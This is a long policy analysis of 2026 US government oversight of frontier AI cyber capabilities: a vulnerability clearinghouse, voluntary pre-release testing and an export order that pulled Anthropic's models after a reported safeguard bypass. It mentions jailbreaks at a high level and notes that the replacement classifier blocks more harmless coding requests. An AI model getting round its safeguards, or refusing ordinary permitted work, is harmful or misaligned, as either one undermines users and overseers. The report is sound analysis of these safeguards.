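Reporting a flaw to the government helps defenders if someone who can act on the information gets it sooner than they otherwise would. When the flaw is in one company's product, the finder can tell the company directly, and going through a government office may only add delay. A central office is much more useful when many products contain the same faulty code. In 2021 attackers began exploiting a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in many commercial products. Few of the companies that made these products had kept records of the open-source code they used, so CISA and the industry needed months to find and fix the affected software.

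Governments also know things about attackers that people who find flaws usually don't, such as which industries a criminal group is targeting. They can use this to tell volunteers which flaws to fix first and small water companies which patches are urgent. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), most of the support for Gold Eagle among the experts interviewed was for this kind of warning.

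But Moussouris argues that a clearinghouse can't produce a single ranking of which flaws to patch first that is right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. She says that two or perhaps three of the four criteria in CISA's patching directive depend on the organisation. That count looks high, since exposure to the internet is the only criterion CISA leaves each agency to judge, but exposure alone can change a deadline by weeks.

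Staffing may be a bigger problem. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC did not have the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months for review. Gold Eagle would then add a government queue in front of the maintainers' own. She also doubted that Treasury was the right manager, because researchers and software makers have built trust with CERT/CC over decades but not with Treasury.

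Some critics see no need for Gold Eagle. The Linux Foundation, the security company Chainguard, and IBM with its subsidiary Red Hat had already started similar projects. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the software security company Corridor, said that the private sector was doing a great job and that the government should restore CISA's staff and partnerships instead. Rebuilding CISA would help whether or not there is a clearinghouse. But private projects can't draw on classified knowledge of foreign attackers' plans, and several separate projects can duplicate one another's work.

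Pooling also creates a central file of unfixed flaws that thieves could target. When Gold Eagle launched, its administrators were still building a system for distributing reports of flaws without leaking them.

### Flaws that governments keep

The government could also keep reported flaws for spying instead of having them fixed. The executive order required Treasury to consult the director of the NSA when it set up Gold Eagle. CERT/CC belongs to the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre sponsored by the Defense Department, and K&L Gates notes that such centres must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsors. There is no public evidence that the NSA uses Gold Eagle's reports for spying, but two weeks after the launch the government had not explained how it would keep the reports confidential.

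American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017, to decide whether to tell the maker about a flaw or keep it secret. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public sends it to a secretariat at the NSA with a recommendation. Other agencies with an interest have five working days to agree or object. If they can't settle a disagreement, a board from ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board includes Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security as well as the CIA and the Defense Department.

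The board considers how many people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do and how likely others are to find it. It weighs these against the flaw's value for spying, military operations and police work. It also considers American companies and relations with allies. The rules favour disclosure and require a yearly review of any flaw the government keeps secret. They exempt flaws found in open, unclassified research at federally funded centres, although the NSA secretariat must still be notified of them. It is unclear how the rules apply to Gold Eagle's reports.

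The best-known failure involved a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA reportedly used for more than five years. The agency warned Microsoft only after learning that its exploit, EternalBlue, had been stolen. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May, the WannaCry worm used the exploit to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Slow patching was also to blame, since the hospitals had had two months to install the patch, but they would have had years if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it.

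### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, China has required companies that supply software or network equipment there to report any flaw in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it. The rule also restricts publishing a flaw before a patch exists, and bars people from giving details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

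Few makers can write and distribute a patch in 48 hours, and even the Glasswing firms typically took weeks to publish a flaw. The Chinese state can therefore learn about many flaws, and could exploit them, weeks before users can protect themselves. In 2022 Microsoft suggested that the rule had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese state hackers' use of zero-days. In 2023 researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traced how reports to the ministry could reach China's main civilian spy agency. Neither finding proves that a particular attack began with a company's report.

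An engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found the Log4j flaw and reported it first to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the tool and could fix it for users everywhere. The Chinese ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

The EU requires reports only of flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so a European agency learns of far fewer secret flaws that it could use for spying.

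### How far the safeguards go

American participants have more control than Chinese companies do. They can tell the maker about a flaw before they tell Gold Eagle, and then no agency can keep it from the maker. CERT/CC's policy is to publish a flaw 45 days after first contacting the maker, with or without a patch, with some exceptions. But 45 days is long enough to break into computers, and many users take longer to patch. The equities board can restrict the government's use of a flaw while the maker works on a fix, but the rules don't require it to.

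As another safeguard, the 2015 law limits how the government may use shared information. The permitted purposes include protecting computer systems and investigating certain crimes, but not foreign espionage. However, the law also has Homeland Security pass the information to other departments, including Defense. If an agency broke the rule, the company that sent the report would probably never find out.

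AI may also make secret flaws less worth keeping. Researchers at the RAND Corporation studied about 200 exploits in 2017 and found that they lasted nearly seven years on average. In a typical year, outsiders discovered only about 6% of the flaws behind them. That share is probably much higher now that many organisations search the same code with similar models. If a rival will soon find a flaw, a government has more reason to get it fixed, but also more reason to exploit it immediately.

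The NSA has had Mythos Preview since at least April, so it hardly needs Gold Eagle to find flaws. The flaws the NSA finds itself may be a bigger problem, because the equities process has only handled small numbers. The US government reported disclosing 39 flaws through the process in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten that had first come up for review in earlier years, but it keeps the number it held back secret. If the NSA found even a tenth of the 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing turned up in about a month, a board of ten agencies could not debate them one by one. It would have to decide on whole categories of flaws or leave most of the choices to the NSA.

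## Voluntary testing agreements and how voluntary they are

Companies report flaws to Gold Eagle only if they want to. The US government also depends on developers' consent to test cyber-capable models before release, but critics doubt that the developers can really say no. A testing arrangement is fully voluntary if it passes four tests:

1. A company may refuse to take part.
2. A company that refuses suffers no penalty.
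3. The company knows the terms before it agrees.
4. A company that has joined may leave.

An arrangement can pass some of these tests and fail others. If a software company may refuse a security inspection but the government then stops buying from it, the inspection passes the first test and fails the second. The second test is the hardest to judge from outside because officials rarely put threats in writing and may have other reasons for an act that looks like punishment.

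### CAISI's agreements with developers

The oldest American arrangement is a set of agreements between developers and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

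Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the companies give CAISI access to models before release, and CAISI can keep testing them afterwards. The companies frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can also work in classified settings, where they can use attack methods that the government keeps secret. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that had not yet been released. NIST did not say which safeguards are removed for a given test, or how long before launch CAISI receives the model.

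CAISI shares information with the developer, which may use it to improve the product. NIST's description includes no requirement that the developer change anything. Other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security who can join the tests and comment on them.

The public learns much less. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) says CAISI was ordered in June to stop publishing reports on advanced models. ValueTheMarkets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* attributes the order to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. These are minor outlets,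 and CAISI published scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 a month later, although it did so as a comparison in its assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2.

For the companies that signed, the agreements do fairly well on the four tests. Each company negotiated its own terms and so knew them, although the renegotiation shows that a new administration can reopen them. NIST's announcement contains nothing about how a company can leave, and none is known to have tried. The nearest case is in Britain, where Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September, with no known penalty.

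But the companies can't be sure who will be reading the results in a year. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), a Taiwanese report that cites Reuters. In September, President Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Morales' *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). As a result, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

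A more important change came in October. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Bringing the testers closer to the people who make AI policy may speed up decisions, but a developer might speak less freely to the White House than to a measurement agency.

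### The pressure on Meta

In June, Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the New York Times, reported that the administration was pressing the company to submit its models for review. *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) described tense negotiations between Meta's policy staff and the Commerce Department. Meta's public reply was conciliatory: "We hope to sign the agreement soon," quoted in the title of Hale (2026).

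When these reports appeared on 24 June, a Commerce Department order had kept Anthropic's two newest models off the market for 12 days, so Meta's negotiators already knew the department had this power.

Neither side seems to have announced a signature since, but Meta has moved closer to the government. It attended the White House briefing on the new testing framework in August. On 29 September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed an accord with Trump alongside leaders of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that he helped shape the accord and began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before.

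The accord is officially called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company promises to set up internal controls, have an independent outside auditor check that they work, and have a board committee read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and posted its text online. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

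The accord passes the third test because anyone can read it. But its reported steps do not include giving the government a model to test. Meta therefore joined its rivals in a public commitment without, as far as anyone knows, agreeing to the testing the Commerce Department had asked for.

Meta's case is the best evidence that a company can resist pressure to sign. Five competitors had signed and the administration wanted Meta to join them, but the only known consequence for Meta was some unwelcome press coverage. It may have avoided worse because its models mattered less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have a clear lead over other American developers, so officials worried about hacking would have had less reason to punish Meta.

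### Section 3 of the June order

Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that in early May the White House was considering a stricter plan, which would have required the Pentagon to test any model that federal, state or local governments used. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, took a voluntary approach instead.

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

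The benchmark is a classified measure of how good a model is at cyber operations. A model that passes its threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify and must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others, but doesn't need their agreement.

The government has good reasons to keep such a benchmark secret. The tasks might reveal how the NSA breaks into networks, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. But secrecy also prevents a company from working out for itself whether its model is covered. The company has to ask, and under the order, the framework should let it do so while the model is in development. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

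Once a model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft of the order reportedly asked for 90 days. Press accounts often describe the period as 30 days before public release, but trusted partners may get the model well before the public does. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and security companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

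Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week. The order does not make release depend on the test results or require the government to finish testing first. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify the risks. Whether it is long enough depends mainly on how much work the testers have done beforehand. AISI needed four days for GPT-6.2 Astra in November because it had already built its test network.

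The framework is also supposed to set rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use. The rules on use matter most, because the NSA spies as well as defends, and for up to a month it could have a better tool for finding flaws than almost anyone outside the developer. The order leaves it to the framework to say whether the agency may use a model it is testing to look for flaws in foreign systems.

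Under the order, the developer and the government then "collaborate" to choose the trusted partners who get the model early. Officials help draw up the list, whereas in April the White House could only object to Anthropic's list after the company had proposed it. The order provides no way to settle disagreements, so in principle the company still makes the final decision because it runs the model.

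Section 3 ends with a statement that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this statement applies only to section 3, so it doesn't stop a department from using its powers under another law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later. A later clause says the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that thought officials had turned the voluntary scheme into a licensing requirement would have to sue under some other law.

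Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without a statute authorizing it, and that the courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. That protects companies much more against a formal requirement than against an informal request, because a company that agrees to a request has nothing to challenge.

### A framework that only participants may read

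The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller ones. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) called that document a draft and wrote that it was unclear whether it was final.

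The White House did not plan to publish its AI framework. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and uninvited companies did not know what the framework contained. An official argued that just because the details were unclassified did not mean that "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so the administration is keeping the framework private by choice. The reasons for hiding the benchmark apply poorly to the framework, because attackers would learn very little from rules on how long the government keeps a model, who may use it and what happens to the results. Publishing those rules would be more informative for allies. Britain, Japan and the EU all have an interest in whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner,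 which nobody outside the process knows.

People who agree on little else objected to the decision. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called it "baffling" and said that the country could not regulate such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, also criticized it. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* adds that, judging from leaks, the framework does not address many of the main concerns about AI safety. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that several senators wrote to the administration to request information.

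The framework was unpublished when CBS News reported on it on 10 September and remained so in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) wrote that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The framework therefore passes the third test only for some companies. A developer at the August briefing could read the terms before deciding whether to take part, but a start-up that was not invited could not, and might not learn that its model was covered until it asked.

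### Releases under review

The clearest example of government review came before the framework existed. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it gave the model to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved the launch, and OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July.

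Accounts of how the partners were chosen differ. OpenAI said it had told the government who was taking part. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis company RANE, describes the partners as entities the government had vetted. OpenAI still controlled access if the government only received the list, but it had given up part of that control if officials had to approve each name.

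Google's review attracted less attention. The company said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

It is unclear whether any model has gone through the finished framework. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic has released Mythos 5.1. American testers had Mythos 5.1 before its release, but Anthropic could have supplied it under its older agreement with CAISI. The threshold, the framework and the results are not public, so a company could follow every step without outsiders being able to tell.

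### Whether this amounts to licensing

Under a licensing system, releasing a model without permission is illegal. Adam Conner, who wrote the articles for Lawfare and the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the United States now has the functional equivalent. In his account, the administration decides what standards the strongest models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. This system emerged from the combination of the export order against Anthropic, the limited launch of GPT-5.6, the approval in July and the secret framework. Conner thinks OpenAI agreed to the government's request partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

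Conner worries most about abuse. An administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It could delay one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to a model's answers about politics. Conner offers no evidence that any of this has happened, but under the present rules the public might never find out if it did.

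He does not object to the government having the power to stop a model. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he wants Congress to define the power, make it temporary, require disclosure, and let courts and Congress overrule its use.

Critics on the right reached a similar conclusion earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the order was really setting up an involuntary system of approval before release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, explains that such a system gives officials so much power because a lab can't earn money from a model until it is launched. Whoever controls the launch can therefore ask for concessions that have nothing to do with safety.

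To argue that testing is voluntary, the administration can point to its order, which rules out a licence under section 3 and sets no penalty for staying out. Leading developers commented on the framework before it was final. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 gave way to a general release in less than two weeks, and there is no public case of the government permanently blocking a model. In September Trump was still praising the companies for "self-policing", though that term does not fit an industry that needs his permission.

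Conner writes that the administration is punishing companies that don't comply with its requests, but he doesn't show that Anthropic had refused a test. Anthropic had been under a testing agreement since 2024. The export order therefore doesn't show that refusing to be tested brings a penalty, only that agreeing to be tested doesn't protect a company.

The GPT-5.6 launch is harder for the administration to explain. OpenAI was legally free to release the model on 26 June and wanted to, but it held back because officials asked, and waited until they were satisfied. It said publicly that it did not want this to become the "long-term default". Two weeks after the export order, OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it refused, so the arrangement was not voluntary in practice for that launch, even though it was legally voluntary.

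"De facto licensing" thus fairly describes how the government treated the leading developers in June and July. The term fits Meta poorly, and there is too little public evidence to judge whether it has applied since August. The best evidence that the agreements are voluntary would be a developer that refused a request, released a covered model anyway and faced no consequences, but no such case is known.

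An informal licence can also be worse for companies than a formal one. A statute would normally set criteria and a deadline, and an applicant could appeal against a refusal. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the government can suspend a developer's main product "under criteria the public has never seen". The counterargument is that a formal licence would be permanent and probably extend to more models, while an informal one can lapse when officials lose interest.

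### What testing by consent does well

Voluntary testing can start quickly. The administration went from an executive order to a finished framework in two months, while Congress has struggled all year to renew an existing law on sharing threat information. Agreements are also easier to revise than laws, which matters when models improve this fast. A threshold that Congress wrote into law in the spring would probably have needed changing by autumn.

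Developers may also be more candid when testing is voluntary. A company that expects advice in return has good reason to hand over a model with its safeguards off and say where it thinks the weaknesses are. If the result could stop a launch worth billions of dollars, its lawyers will want to control what the testers see. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to face probing questions about how they designed and trained their models and how they tried to make the models misbehave. Companies will answer more fully if they don't expect their answers to be used against them. Informal pressure makes them less candid, so the administration may have made its own tests less informative when it pressured OpenAI.

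The developer knows how to get the best performance out of its model, which matters because a badly designed test can make a dangerous model look harmless. The government knows how foreign states attack networks and which American systems are weakest, but it is short of technical staff. The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it leaves unclear which organisations will do much of the technical work. CAISI's changes of leadership have probably made testing harder.

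### Large firms and bad results

The process favours large companies. Three leading labs commented on the rules before anyone else saw them. A company like Google also has lawyers, employees with security clearances and plenty of other income while a launch is delayed, whereas a start-up with one product may run short of money in a month. Trusted partners also get to use the best available tool before their competitors, and the government helps choose the partners.

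The damage to small firms is limited for now because few of them can build a model capable enough to pass the threshold. More will be able to as costs fall. Developers cannot recall open-weight models after release, so only testing before release can prevent harm. Officials discussed open models at the August briefing, but what they decided is not public. Chinese developers have no testing agreements, and CAISI tests their models after release.

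A bigger weakness is that the testers can do little about a bad result. If CAISI found that a simple trick made a new model write working exploits against hospital software, it could tell the developer, which could then strengthen the safeguards, postpone the launch or release the model anyway. Neither the agreements, as NIST describes them, nor the June order gives CAISI the power to require stronger safeguards or a delay. The NSA director's decision that a model is covered imposes no duty on the developer either.

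Officials who want more than that have to persuade the company or use a power that Congress created for another purpose. An export order is one such power, but a very blunt one. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that a power to require a specific fix, or to delay one feature while the rest of the model goes on sale, would fit most bad results better than a complete shutdown.

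Testing before release also misses what happens inside the companies. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened during OpenAI's own security tests. The order's 30 days count back from a planned release to partners, so under the order the government would not see a model that a developer keeps for its own use. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said after the summer's incidents that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". Arnold wants companies to be required to report such incidents and the government to be able to investigate them and see more of how developers use models internally.

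## The 2026 US order that stopped a model's distribution

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary testing, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a binding private notice that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter covered the public Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

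### Eighteen days in June

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the problem, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The White House asked the NSA to help review it, and the agency replied that the safeguards could be removed, according to unnamed people cited in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

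Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to an Anthropic source in Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a national security threat but gave no details. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

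Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

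On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), listing organisations that could use Mythos 5 without a licence. Their foreign employees, and Anthropic's, could use it too. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. The letter cleared more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, with Commerce relying on a list of approved users instead of the safeguards.

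Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June in a third letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in more than 99% of cases, the classifier stops the technique Amazon found. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

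When Anthropic announced the return, it promised to give the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with the testers, supply computing power for government research, and report serious bypasses quickly. It said some of this continued older work. Neither side has said that the promises were a condition of lifting the order, but in the letter that restored Mythos 5, Lutnick cited a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

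### Two accounts of the danger

The government never published its reasons, so they must be inferred from what officials told reporters and posted online. The presidential adviser David Sacks gave the fullest account, writing that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He called the export order a reluctant step and denied that it was related to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A senior official quoted by Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the company's "recklessness".

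Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the danger. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the bypass turned up a few minor flaws, all already known, and it found that other public models could find them without any bypass. In Anthropic's later, more thorough tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do that too, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release.

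Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But the security expert Alex Stamos reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and also found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes him as saying that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. The government has published nothing that contradicts him.

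Officials may have worried less about what this bypass had produced than about what a later one might make possible. Anthropic distinguishes a narrow bypass, which unlocks one kind of behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks most of what the safeguards are meant to block. No tester had found a universal bypass for Fable 5, but Anthropic thought people would probably find such bypasses eventually. One that worked on Fable 5 would have given the public something close to Mythos 5, so a cautious official could reasonably have treated Amazon's report as an early warning. But this reasoning applies to any strong model that depends on safeguards, and Anthropic objected that such a standard would stop nearly all new releases.

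### How export law applies to a running model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally publishes a list of controlled items and the countries for which they need a licence. It can also impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public notice or comment, by sending it an "is-informed" letter.

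The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the Anthropic order unprecedented in breadth because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

The order was lawful only if the regulations covered the models. Commerce appears to have treated them as "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not identify any such item. If the models themselves were the controlled technology, the department was taking that view for the first time of a model rather than its weights (its parameters) or source code.

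Giving people access also had to count as an export. Sending technology abroad clearly counts, and so does releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. The law calls this second kind a "deemed export" and treats it as an export to that person's home country. The rule exists because a foreign engineer who learns in California how to make a controlled chip can take the knowledge home without carrying anything through customs. Permanent residents, like citizens, do not count as foreigners.

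Lutnick's order would require a licence for a French engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office to download the weights of Fable 5, for a French student in Boston to ask the model a question, and for a bank in Paris to do the same. The engineer would have the whole model, so her download would very probably be a deemed export to France. The student and the bank would get only answers, while the weights and source code stayed on Anthropic's computers.

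Until June, Commerce had not usually treated remote use as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting customers use software over the internet is not an export if the company doesn't transfer the technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website when the letter went out, and cloud companies had relied on them for years. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 BIS said merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

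In January the House passed a bill to cover this, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes the bill as a sign that the House thought existing law did not cover remote use. The inference is fair but not conclusive, since lawmakers sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

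Commerce could argue that using a model amounts to extracting it, because a rival can send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has often accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. But the regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled person can laboriously work out the source code from it. Harvard Law Review argues that the possibility of distillation is no stronger a reason to apply the rule.

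Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. A working exploit that the model writes might be information needed to develop software for cyberattacks, and the regulations cover some of that software. Sending the exploit to a foreigner could then be an export. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than particular answers. On this theory, a ban on all foreign use would be necessary only if Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers, and whether they could was in dispute.

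Lutnick cited two legal grounds for requiring a licence. One is a regulation on exports that could help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about those services. A Chinese group had also reportedly accessed an Anthropic model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. But the regulation is a poor basis for a ban that also covers people with no connection to those services, such as Canadian civilians.

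The other ground is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on new technology essential to national security. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation and public notice process in that section (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no review by other departments and that an is-informed letter did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). He may be right about the rule on military intelligence, but his answer does not address the members' question about new technology, which concerned a requirement in the statute.

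The legal case therefore looks reasonable for the weights, weak for foreigners who only send questions to the model, and weakest for people who do so from inside the United States.

### The withdrawn rule on model weights

The Biden administration had tried a narrower control, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It exempted models whose weights were already public. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule, arguing that it stifled American innovation.

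A developer could have worked out in advance whether it needed a licence under the 2025 rule by counting the calculations used in training, but nobody could have done that with the June order. The 2025 rule would have made it harder to move a model to a data centre abroad, but it would not have affected the public, because users of Fable 5 never receive the weights. It also would not have stopped a foreign criminal who got past the safeguards of a model running in America.

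Dropping the rule removed the control category in which Commerce could most easily have listed model weights. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could still publish a control in its temporary category for new technologies. All developers would then know which abilities worry the government.

### Whether the order was justified

The argument for the order is that the danger was serious, the government had no faster way to deal with it, and the restrictions lasted less than three weeks. Each of these claims is partly right.

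Officials had reason to worry on 12 June if the NSA had told them that the safeguards could be bypassed. They could not know how long it would take someone to find a universal bypass. But the order did not fit that danger well. An American criminal could still lawfully have used Fable 5, and lost access only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. The order also covered Mythos 5, which was available only to selected defenders and needed no bypass because its safeguards were already lighter. By barring Anthropic's foreign staff, the order may have kept some of the researchers who could fix the problem away from the model.

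Without published criteria, it is hard to know whether the government would have treated another company the same way. The members of Congress asked Lutnick whether his department had judged all models by the same standard. According to Rozenshtein, the department reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. This added to a suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the order proved the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

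The courts have ruled on the Pentagon's measures but not on the export order. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a security risk in retaliation for public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. In September a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither ruling is much evidence of Lutnick's motives. The administration also restricted OpenAI's next model two weeks after the order, so hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation.

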